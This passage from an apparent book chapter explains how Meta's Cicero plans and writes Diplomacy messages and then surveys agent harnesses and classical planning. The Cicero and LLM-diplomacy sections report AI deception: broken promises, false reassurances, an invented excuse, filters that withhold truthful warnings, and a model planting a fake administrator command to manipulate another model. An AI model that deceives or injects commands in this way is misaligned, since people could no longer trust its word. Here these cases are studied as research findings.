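Here $u_i$ is the player's expected value given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation network's prediction. The last term measures how far the policy departs from that prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing. With the other players' policies held fixed, the solution multiplies each action's probability under $\tau_i$ by $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, where $Q$ is the action's expected value, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

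Suppose, for example, that the imitation network gives odds of nine to one that England will withdraw, but attacking would be worth 0.2 more to England. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds become $9e^{-0.2}$ to one, or about an 88% chance of withdrawal. With $\lambda = 0.05$, they become $9e^{-4}$ to one, or about 14%. Cicero therefore never has to classify England's message as honest or deceptive.

The values come from networks that Meta trained through self-play, where the program plays against itself. An earlier program, trained by self-play alone for a version of the game without dialogue, did badly with people because it didn't share their conventions. Meta therefore penalised Cicero during training for straying too far from human play.

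Cicero then looks for the orders that respond best to its predictions. If England accepts the truce, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, so it pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England's reply is hostile, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it attacks England. If England agrees only if Cicero leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because the full deal would leave it too vulnerable.

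These orders become part of the intent, the input that controls the next message. An intent lists the orders Cicero plans for itself and orders for the player it is writing to. For the recipient, Cicero picks the orders that would help Cicero most from those that a person might plausibly propose and the recipient might carry out. A separate network that imitates human players fills in the orders for later turns.

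A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Meta had further trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games, writes the message. If the intent is for England to land an army in Belgium with French help, the model generates the message "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" to France. If the intent on the same board is to help France take Belgium, it generates an offer of support.

In tournament games, 16 classifiers trained to spot nonsense rejected 53% of draft messages before they reached the other player (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Another filter removes drafts that make the intended orders seem less likely. A third reruns the planner on each draft and rejects those that would lower the expected value of Cicero's plan, for example by telling an enemy where an attack will come.

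Every message that Cicero sends or receives triggers a new round of planning. When the turn ends, it submits the most recent plan.

### Labels for messages that had none

The language model had to learn how intents relate to messages, but the records of human games contain only messages and orders, not the intents behind them. Andreas raised the same problem about training data in general. Each message could be labeled with the orders the players went on to submit, but that label is wrong if the writer was lying or if later messages changed the plan.

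Meta's researchers defined a message's intent as the orders the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there. They trained a network to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. To find these turns, they estimated how likely each was to be followed by an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn".

To label a message, the researchers cut the conversation off right after it and added two invented messages in which both players confirm that they have entered "those orders". The network then predicted the orders. On a small set of hand-labelled messages, the predicted orders matched the message's content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

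The supplement includes an equation that closely resembles the sum over authors' intentions in Andreas's argument. If $x$ is the situation, $y$ the message and $z$ the intent, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid x).$$

An ordinary language model has to infer what a human player in this situation would intend, and the last factor represents that inference. In Cicero, a planner chooses the intent $z$ instead. Cicero keeps the other factor, the mapping from intents to words that it learned from people.

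This is close to Andreas's proposal to translate a system's goals into the model's own representation of intentions. However, Meta wrote intents as lists of orders and taught the model what they mean, rather than searching the model for a representation that pre-training had already formed. This required labelling every training message automatically, whereas Andreas had hoped that annotating a small number of documents might be enough.

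Two Diplomacy experts from the team rated messages in 126 situations, without knowing which version of the model had written each one.

| What the model was given | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Adding the intent reduced the share of messages that didn't fit the plan from 17% to 7%, before any filtering. The versions without an intent probably did this well because many messages are too vague to contradict a plan.

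### The league result and what explains it

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Meta told them only afterwards that one of them had been a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so an equal share would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

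All 40 games used the complete system, so they don't show how much the messages contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of communication and strategy. Copies of Cicero played all seven powers in 180 games, but only three could send messages. In a third of the games, those three sent their usual messages. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

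The best of these conditions, with only messages about actions, yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more. But copies of Cicero share a planner, so their messages may carry little new information, and messages could matter more in games with people.

The researchers also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, partly because it held 99 of the 168 seats. It would have won about 14 if every seat had had the same chance. The supply-centre counts are better evidence of its strength. Cicero averaged more centres than the human players with every power, with the smallest difference as Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and the largest as Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

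To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people for their planned orders before each negotiation and recorded Cicero's initial intents. An attempt counted as successful if the other player's final orders included a suggested move that hadn't been in the original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded them in 10.9%. The players knew they were facing a program and became good at recognising it, so they may have discounted its advice.

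Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication. The evidence is good, but it is indirect for games against people, because no version of Cicero that sent no messages played them for comparison. Cicero's design also makes the conclusion plausible, since the system evaluated dialogue by its effect on the current turn's orders and, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, did not model how its messages affected relationships over a whole game.

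### Honest messages and broken promises

Cicero's messages are based on the orders it intends to play. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the resulting dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which includes professional players' accounts of the system, describes this honesty as a strategic choice. One of the developers went further and claimed that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally.

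Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game transcripts for *AI Deception* and found cases they consider incompatible with this claim. Playing France, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another case, it arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England protection against any invasion there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. After a ten-minute outage, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

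Replanning can account for the demilitarised zone. Cicero chooses its orders using

$$\arg\max_a \; u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003,$$

where the second term favours orders that fit the conversation. Suppose that, given the conversation, orders that break a promise are 100 times less likely than orders that keep it. The penalty for breaking the promise is then $0.003 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.014. If values are measured as shares of the final score (an assumption of this calculation, which is not in the paper), Cicero will break the promise to gain as little as 1.4 percentage points.

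Cicero computes a new intent after every message, so a message can be sincere when sent and false by the end of the turn, even though no step in the program is a decision to lie. For Bratman, an intention includes a commitment that persists, which Cicero's intents lack because they are recomputed so often.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. This is a good argument against replanning as the whole explanation. The planner may never have controlled the promise, since an intent is a list of orders and cannot express "I will defend you if someone invades". The language model may have written the promise by imitating human players, who often lie in this game. The invented girlfriend must also have come from imitation, because no list of orders could call for her.

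However, the filters make it harder to defend Cicero as honest. One of them can remove a truthful message because it would warn the victim of an attack. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. A program that filters out warnings to protect its expected score comes close to meeting this definition, even if every message it sends is true.

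None of this shows that Cicero lied more than people do. A detector used by Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of messages between people. Only about half of the flagged messages were correctly identified, so the comparison is rough. Players nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

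### General models without a planner

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner or any training on the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025) built a harness that describes the board to a model in text. For each unit, it lists the nearest enemies, nearby supply centres and legal moves. The prompt also contains past orders, the player's relationships with the other powers and a private strategic diary. The model negotiates for several rounds and then writes its orders in standard notation.

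In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, while the smallest models scored around 30. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid. Without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points, perhaps because alliances had discouraged o3 from taking territory.

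The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, at first ordered its units to hold their position 58.9% of the time. A prompt that told it to be aggressive and described its units as "conquistadors, not castle guards" reduced this to 24.1%. Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten with this prompt, up from three. The prompt also gave tactical advice and examples, which may explain part of the improvement.

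Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the promises that four models made in eight games each and to check them against the orders that followed. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. The models most often broke promises to support another player's units (66% to 76%), while they broke only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Models often write invalid support orders, so some of the broken support promises were probably mistakes.

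The harness cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake or a change of plan. Cicero's planner records the orders behind each message, so researchers can compare the message with those orders. A general model generates the plan, the promise and the orders as text from the same network, and nothing forces them to agree. The experiments also tested the models only as France, against weak opponents and no human players, so they don't show whether these models would beat Cicero or a good human player.

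Studies from 2026 test newer models in simpler games, with researchers again setting the goal through instructions. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models fight a war with limited information and can exchange messages freely. GPT-5.5 was undefeated, though it played only seven matches. Near the end, 28% of the losing models' messages threatened something the sender could not carry out. Models announced tank production 41% of the time but missile silo construction only 14% of the time, which could be concealment or simply forgetfulness.

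Two other papers from 2026 examine "cheap talk", meaning messages that are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest, while *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such messages make play more stable. The findings are compatible, since a promise can help two players coordinate even if neither is certain to keep it. In the second paper, the prompt instructs each model to maximise its nation's points and describes messages as tools for influencing behaviour, so a model that uses its messages strategically is partly following instructions.

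### What each method guarantees

An instruction is the most flexible way to set an intention, because an engineer can use it for any goal that words can describe. But it guarantees little, because the model may misread it or give more weight to something else in the context. Other players' messages enter the same context as the instruction. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model playing Turkey inserted a fake command from an administrator into its diplomatic messages to Mistral-Small, which was playing the other powers. Mistral-Small became less hostile in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. The researchers had not warned Mistral-Small about such commands, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

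Cicero's intents are an example of a control code, a separate input that the model has learned to follow. Other players cannot write to this input directly. They can influence the planner, but it rejects proposals that would weaken Cicero's position too much. The match between intents and messages can also be measured. About 7% of drafts didn't fit the plan, and the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the bad messages in its own test while removing 24% of all messages. If both results applied to the same drafts, about 3% of the messages that passed would still not fit the plan, or roughly four per game.

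That assurance holds only at the moment Cicero sends a message, and only for intentions that a list of orders can express. Cicero's intents couldn't make it ask a question, explain a move or reveal information selectively. Meta's team considered richer intents, including ones that controlled the tone of a message, but these were harder to label and harder for the planner to choose. They were also more likely to put the language model in situations unlike those in its training data.

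Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes what a model tends to say in every context. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) trained three fairly small models on 18,420 turns of dialogue from human players who were gaining supply centres. The models then used compliments, apologies and rapport more as people do, but their use of reassurance changed less. The researchers did not test whether the models won more games. Even if the models did win more, this training would only give them a general style of negotiating, and another part of the system would still have to choose whom to attack each turn.

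Engineers already combine these methods whenever they give instructions to a post-trained model. An engineer who sets the goal in text can recover part of Cicero's assurance that messages match the plan by having the harness store the plan separately and check each message against it before sending. For the system to keep its promises, the harness would also have to store them and give the planner a reason to honour them.

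## Memory, tools and the loop around the model

Cicero's messages could follow a plan because a program stored the plan and passed it to the language model as input. The model in a general agentic system needs this kind of support for nearly everything it does. Since the model only outputs text and keeps nothing between calls, the software around it, called the harness, has to supply memory, access to files and reports of whether the last command worked. Researchers disagree about how much the harness should also organise the model's reasoning.

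### One turn of the loop

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, divides an agentic system into a policy $\pi_\theta$ (the language model), a memory $\mathcal{M}$, a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$, a set of verifiers $\mathcal{V}$ that check proposed actions, and an environment $\mathcal{E}$. At each step $t$, the harness reads an observation $o_t$ from the environment and fetches relevant notes $m_t$ from memory. The model uses both to propose an action $a_t$, which it draws from the distribution

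$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t, o_t).$$

The rest of the step can be written as a single function $H$, which stands for the harness:

$$(\mathcal{E}_{t+1}, \mathcal{M}_{t+1}) = H(\mathcal{E}_t, \mathcal{M}_t, a_t).$$

Inside $H$, the verifiers check the proposal, a tool carries it out if it passes, and the harness records the result in memory.

Take the system that was repairing a failing software test, and suppose that the test checks how a program reads dates. Its twelfth step might go like this:

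1. **Observation.** The harness reads the output of the last test run. For the input "03/04", the test expected 3 April and the program returned 4 March.
2. **Retrieval.** The harness searches its stored notes and finds one from the third step, which records that this customer's files put the day first.
3. **Proposal.** The harness joins the user's request, the list of tools, the note and the test output into one prompt. The model responds with a structured request to edit one line of the date-reading code.
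4. **Validation.** The harness checks that the request has the right format, that the file belongs to the project and that the user has permitted edits.
5. **Execution.** The harness changes the file, runs the test again and captures the output.
6. **Memory update.** The harness adds the edit and its result to the log. It may also store a new note, such as "day order fixed, two other tests still fail".

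The language model runs only in the third step, unless the harness also calls it to write the notes. Its only input in the third step is text that the harness selected. If the search had missed the note about the customer's files, the model might have changed the test instead of fixing the program.

The fourth step separates what the model proposes from what the system does. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a harness around that separation in *Agentao*. In their design, the application that hosts the agent authorises each action, can ask the user to confirm it and keeps a replayable record. They claim that this makes the system easier to govern and inspect, but they don't claim a formal guarantee of safety. Xu suggests varying the checks with the stakes, so that the system can read a file immediately but needs further evidence or a person's approval to make a payment or delete something.

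### Choosing a skill that will work here

A robot can do only what its engineers have trained it to do, which is far less than a command line allows. If someone asks a language model for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner even when there is none in the room. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a system for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen.

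SayCan does not let the language model write its plan freely. The robot has a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge", and the model scores each description as a possible next line of the plan. For each skill, a value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed if it tries the skill now. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

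$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\, p(\ell_\pi \mid i),$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $s$ the current state, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds. It then adds the description to the plan and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

Here is an example with three skills and invented numbers. The user has spilled a drink, and there is no sponge in view.

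| Skill | Language model's score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge it cannot see. Finding a sponge has the highest product, so the robot does that first. Once it has found one, both columns change. Picking up the sponge might now get 0.70 from the language model and 0.80 from the value function, for a product of 0.56.

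Multiplying makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing and the chance that a successful one helps equals the probability the language model assigns to its description. The second assumption is generous, because that probability also depends on how the engineers worded the description.

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen, these figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, where the number of correct plans fell from seven to two. A simpler alternative, which let the model write freely and matched each line to the nearest available skill, got 74% of plans right. The value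 functions therefore added 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

SayCan's memory can be wrong because it adds each chosen skill to the plan whether or not the robot carried it out. If the robot drops the sponge, the plan still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. The value functions may reveal the failure through their estimates for the next skill, but the language model receives no report of it.

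### Thoughts between actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts the result of each action back into the context and also lets the model write about it. It expands the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all texts. An action in $\mathcal{A}$ goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A text in $\mathcal{L}$, called a thought, has no effect outside the system, but the harness appends it to the context, where it can influence later actions. Andreas considered such a "scratchpad" as a remedy for the model's fixed computation per token, and *ReAct* spreads it over a series of actions.

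The researchers tested the method with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player moves around a simulated house to find and use objects. Each prompt contained two examples of a person completing a similar task. To measure the effect of the thoughts, the researchers removed them from the examples and left everything else the same. Across six selections of examples, the best success rate was 71% with thoughts and 45% without. The worst rate with thoughts was 48%. In one game, the model without thoughts repeatedly tried to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain it. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

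Looking things up also changed the kind of mistakes the model made. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each of two methods on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When the model only reasoned, 56% of its failures involved invented facts or reasoning. When it could also search Wikipedia, none did, but 47% came from other reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Reasoning without searching answered slightly more questions correctly (29.4% against 27.4%). The best method, which switched from searching to reasoning alone when the search ran out of steps, answered 35.1% correctly.

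The explanation for the ALFWorld result is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that neither alternating thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts accounts for the performance. It attributes the success to close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, and finds that replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt performance. Yao and colleagues' comparison does show that thoughts helped in their setting, but they wrote separate examples for each of the six ALFWorld task types, so the model always had a close match to copy from. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect the same benefit on a task for which nobody has prepared an example.

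### Memories that outlast the context

In ReAct, the context is the only memory, and a long enough run will fill it. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early system that faced this problem. A version of ChatGPT controlled the inhabitants of a simulated village, who went to work, talked to their neighbours and made plans. The system recorded everything a character perceived in a "memory stream", a list of short, timestamped sentences. The full list did not always fit into the context and could distract the model even when it did, so the harness had to select from it.

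To do so, it gives every memory a score based on the current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}.$$

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the harness last retrieved the memory, so it falls to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). A model turns the memory and the current situation into vectors, and the harness measures relevance by the angle between them. The harness then rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weights, and fills the prompt with as many of the highest-scoring memories as fit.

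Because the three numbers are added, a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. Suppose a student character is talking about a chemistry test. With invented values, a memory of a break-up might get 0.3 for recency, 1.0 for importance and 0.2 for relevance, or 1.5 in total. A note on which chapters the test covers might get 0.3, 0.1 and 1.0, or 1.4, so the break-up would rank first. Multiplying the scores, as SayCan does, would penalise an irrelevant memory much more heavily, but it would also give low scores to useful notes that are old or unimportant.

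Retrieval alone does not produce general conclusions. When the user asked Klaus, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he passed most often, though they had never had a real conversation. The system therefore adds "reflections". Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness gives the model the latest 100 memories and asks it for three questions it could answer from them. The harness then retrieves memories for each question and has the model draw conclusions, citing the memories that support them. It adds the conclusions to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

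A single stored intention could guide several characters' behaviour for two days. The researchers gave Isabella, who runs a café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited people and decorated the café, one guest invited another, and five characters came at the right time. This is an anecdote from one simulation, but each step required a character to retrieve the right sentence from memory hours after the event it recorded.

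*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scoring scheme. It describes the file of project notes that current coding agents maintain and reread as a descendant of the idea. It also says that compressing memory is often more important than accumulating it. For an agent that has been working for hours, a short, accurate summary of what failed may be more useful than a perfect log.

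Sumers and colleagues introduced a common vocabulary for such designs in 2023 with a framework called CoALA. As Jin and colleagues summarise it, CoALA describes an agent by its memory components, the actions available to it and its procedure for making decisions. Applied to the three systems so far, the scheme gives:

| System | Memory | Actions | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | The skills chosen so far | A fixed list of robot skills | Highest product of usefulness and chance of success |
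| ReAct | Everything in the current context | Tool calls and thoughts | Whatever the model writes next |
| Generative Agents | A searchable record of events and conclusions | Speech and movement in the village | Model output based on retrieved memories |

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) point out that "memory" may refer to a saved state, an event log, a searchable store, the current context or a library of skills. These fail in different ways, so an engineer learns very little from hearing that a system "has memory".

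### Six modules for planning

In all three designs, a single call to the language model has to propose a step, check that the step is allowed and judge whether it helps. The model in Okcu and colleagues' maze walked into walls that it could identify when asked about them separately. Similarly, in earlier work on imaginary buildings, models tried to move between rooms that they could correctly describe as unconnected. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* concludes more generally that models can often do the parts of planning in isolation but struggle to coordinate them.

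Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) from six modules, which they compare to functions of the prefrontal cortex. Each module is a separate call to a language model, with its own instructions and usually two or three examples.

A puzzle from their experiments shows how the modules interact. It is the Tower of Hanoi with numbers in lists instead of disks on pegs, so that the model cannot repeat a solution from its training data. List A contains 0, 1 and 2, lists B and C are empty, and the goal is to move all three numbers to C in ascending order. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can only join a list in which every number is smaller.

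1. The *decomposer* sets a subgoal, which here is to get 1 and 2 into list B so that 0 is free to move.
2. The *actor* proposes two moves. If one of them is to move 1, the *monitor* rejects it because 2 is in the way, explains the error, and the actor tries again. Suppose the actor settles on moving 2 to B or 2 to C.
3. The *predictor* writes out the lists that would result from each move. The actor and monitor then suggest further moves from there, so the search looks two moves ahead.
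4. The *evaluator* estimates how many moves would remain. Moving 2 to C and then 1 to B leaves one move to the subgoal. Starting with 2 to B leaves at least two, so MAP moves 2 to C.
5. The *orchestrator* checks whether the lists match the subgoal. If not, the search starts again from the new position.

MAP does all of this before acting, so every position after the first is a prediction.

The researchers tested GPT-4 with and without this architecture on 24 three-number puzzles. They also removed one component at a time:

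| Method | Puzzles solved | Invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two solved examples | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with examples that include reasoning | 42% | 22% |
| Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method | 6% | 14% |
| MAP | 74% | 0% |
| MAP without the decomposer | 50% | 0% |
| MAP without tree search | 32% | 0% |
| MAP without the monitor | 27% | 31% |

Every component of MAP matters, the monitor most of all. Without tree search or without the monitor, MAP did worse than GPT-4 alone with two solved examples in its prompt. The modules evidently depend on each other, so an engineer who copies only part of the design may end up with a worse system than the plain model.

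Mondal and colleagues examined six failures and found no mistakes by the monitor, predictor or orchestrator. The decomposer chose a bad subgoal in two cases. In all six, the actor at some point failed to propose a useful move and the evaluator failed to select one. So GPT-4 could apply the rules perfectly in separate calls, but it was less reliable at identifying which moves led towards the goal.

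MAP also outperformed simpler methods on other tasks, though by smaller margins. It solved 24% of a set of transport problems, compared with 17% for the best simpler method, and 27.4% of the problems in a block-stacking task with deliberately misleading names, compared with 10.6%. Without examples, it solved only 8.2% of the block-stacking problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 0.2%. The architecture helps with or without examples, but much of its success depends on examples that people wrote for each module and task. The researchers also gave the decomposer a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi. When they gave GPT-4 the same strategy without the modules, its best result rose to 50%, still well short of MAP's 74%.

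The improvement takes a lot of computation. One three-number puzzle, which a person can solve in seven moves or fewer, took about 43 calls to the model and 50,000 input tokens. Looking only one move ahead reduced the number of calls to 32 but lowered the success rate to 55%, while looking three moves ahead took 66 calls without a significant gain. With four numbers, MAP's success rate dropped to 24%, though no other method got above 5%.

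### Fixed modules or a trained loop

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue for designs of this kind in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, using MAP as one example. Language models can be connected in far too many ways for engineers to try them all, and fields such as healthcare rarely have enough data to search for a good design automatically. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have already worked out procedures for planning, communication and exploration. An engineer can assign each step of such a procedure to a model, and people can then see which step produced an error. However, the paper defines a template as a graph without cycles, which suits a pipeline better than an agent, and even MAP needs its actor and monitor to go back and forth.

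The alternative is to train one model to do the coordinating. Reasoning models already do this within a single response. Liu and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as a template with only one module. In an agentic system, reinforcement learning can reward the outcome of a whole run, so the model can learn when to look for information, when to act and how to recover from a mistake. The harness can then just provide tools, carry out permitted actions and return the results, without prescribing an order of thinking.

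Yao and colleagues found early evidence for this approach. The 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse when prompted to alternate thoughts and searches than when prompted with any of three simpler methods. After further training on 3,000 successful examples, they did best with the alternating method. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, which, once trained, beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. This shows that it may be easy to train a small model in a skill that a harness can barely draw out by prompting. However, the models were trained to imitate successful runs, not with reinforcement learning, and were tested on only one set of questions.

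MAP's ablations show that GPT-4 and Llama 3, neither of which is a reasoning model, benefited from external coordination of their planning. If a later model has learned to propose, check and reconsider within its own reasoning text, a separate monitor may add little except extra computation. The evidence for MAP therefore supports the importance of these functions more strongly than the need to put them in separate modules.

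Xu notes that training is difficult because rewards in such tasks may come only at the end of a long run, every attempt uses tool calls and time, and a system in training cannot safely explore actions such as deleting records. Some of the harness must stay outside the model however good the training is. A permission check is useful only if the model's output cannot override it, so even a thin harness needs Xu's validation step.

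### The same model in two harnesses

GPT-4 solved 46% of the number puzzles when given two examples and 74% inside MAP. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, which makes any agent benchmark harder to interpret. The ARC Prize Foundation released one such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts systems into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments, but the frontier models of the time scored close to zero.

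In a hypothetical example, a later model scores 60% on a benchmark of this kind with a plain harness that treats every model alike, and 95% with a harness that has context-management features designed by the model's developer.

The rise from near zero to 60% would count against the view that competence in new environments requires hand-designed modules, because the plain harness has none. But changing the harness while keeping the same model would then add 35 percentage points, most of the remaining gap. Depending on which score a reader saw, the same model would appear either to fail at much of the benchmark or to have little difficulty with it.

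Even then, the two scores would not cleanly separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Better access to earlier observations helps only a model that can use them. The model might also have learned during training to rely on its developer's features, which the plain harness lacks. Running weaker models with the second harness would help separate these explanations. The plain harness is better for comparing models because it stays constant, but an engineer choosing a system to deploy has more reason to care about how the model and harness perform together.

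Context management also partly addresses a limit that Andreas identified in 2022, which was that the models of that time had no separate long-term memory. Harnesses now provide a version of one, such as a memory stream or a file of notes, which can grow without limit while the prompt contains only what the current step needs.

The separation is still incomplete, because a stored memory can only affect the model by returning to the context as text. There it competes with the other text, including inserted sentences like those that redirected the model in Okcu and colleagues' mazes. If the model writes down a false conclusion, the harness may retrieve it as evidence many steps later, and each retrieval raises the memory's recency score under the scheme used in *Generative Agents*.

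Storing a goal also does not make a system pursue it as Bratman's account of intention requires. Fan and Lan compared ten older cognitive architectures with eight current families of agent software and 42 specialised systems. They found that modern systems had adopted many of the old mechanisms for memory and recovery from failure. One combination they did not find was a persistent intention linked to explicit conditions for reconsidering it and to control over which method the system uses. They do not claim that adding this would improve performance. However, in the software example, the note "fix the date test" records the goal without specifying when to abandon an approach that has already failed six times.

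## Planning, and checking the plans

The note "fix the date test" gives a system a goal but not the steps to reach it. Planning means working out those steps. AI researchers studied planning long before language models existed, and they developed exact definitions, programs that search for plans and programs that check them. This makes claims about planning easier to test than most claims about agents.

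### What makes a plan valid

In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, give the standard rule. An action is possible in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it then produces the state

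$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Suppose a van and a parcel are at a depot, and the goal is to have the parcel at a shop:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Van at depot, parcel at depot | Parcel in van | Parcel at depot |
| Drive | Van at depot, road from depot to shop | Van at shop | Van at depot |
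| Unload | Van at shop, parcel in van | Parcel at shop | Parcel in van |

"Load, drive, unload" is a valid plan because each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. "Drive, load, unload" fails at the second step because the van has already left the depot. Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, but finding one can take far longer, because with ten possible actions at every step there are $10^{20}$ sequences of 20 steps.

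Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the actions and another for the objects, initial state and goal. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, though it may take too long to be practical. A sound verifier never accepts an invalid plan. These guarantees hold only for the task as the files describe it. If the road is closed but the files list it as open, a sound planner may still send the van down it.

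### The 2024 objection

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, became the best-known critic of the idea that language models can plan. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argued that they perform "approximate retrieval", reconstructing something similar to the plans in their training data. He accepted that they can provide a lot of knowledge about planning. A model can list what a wedding needs, for example, but an executable plan must also account for how its steps can interfere with one another.

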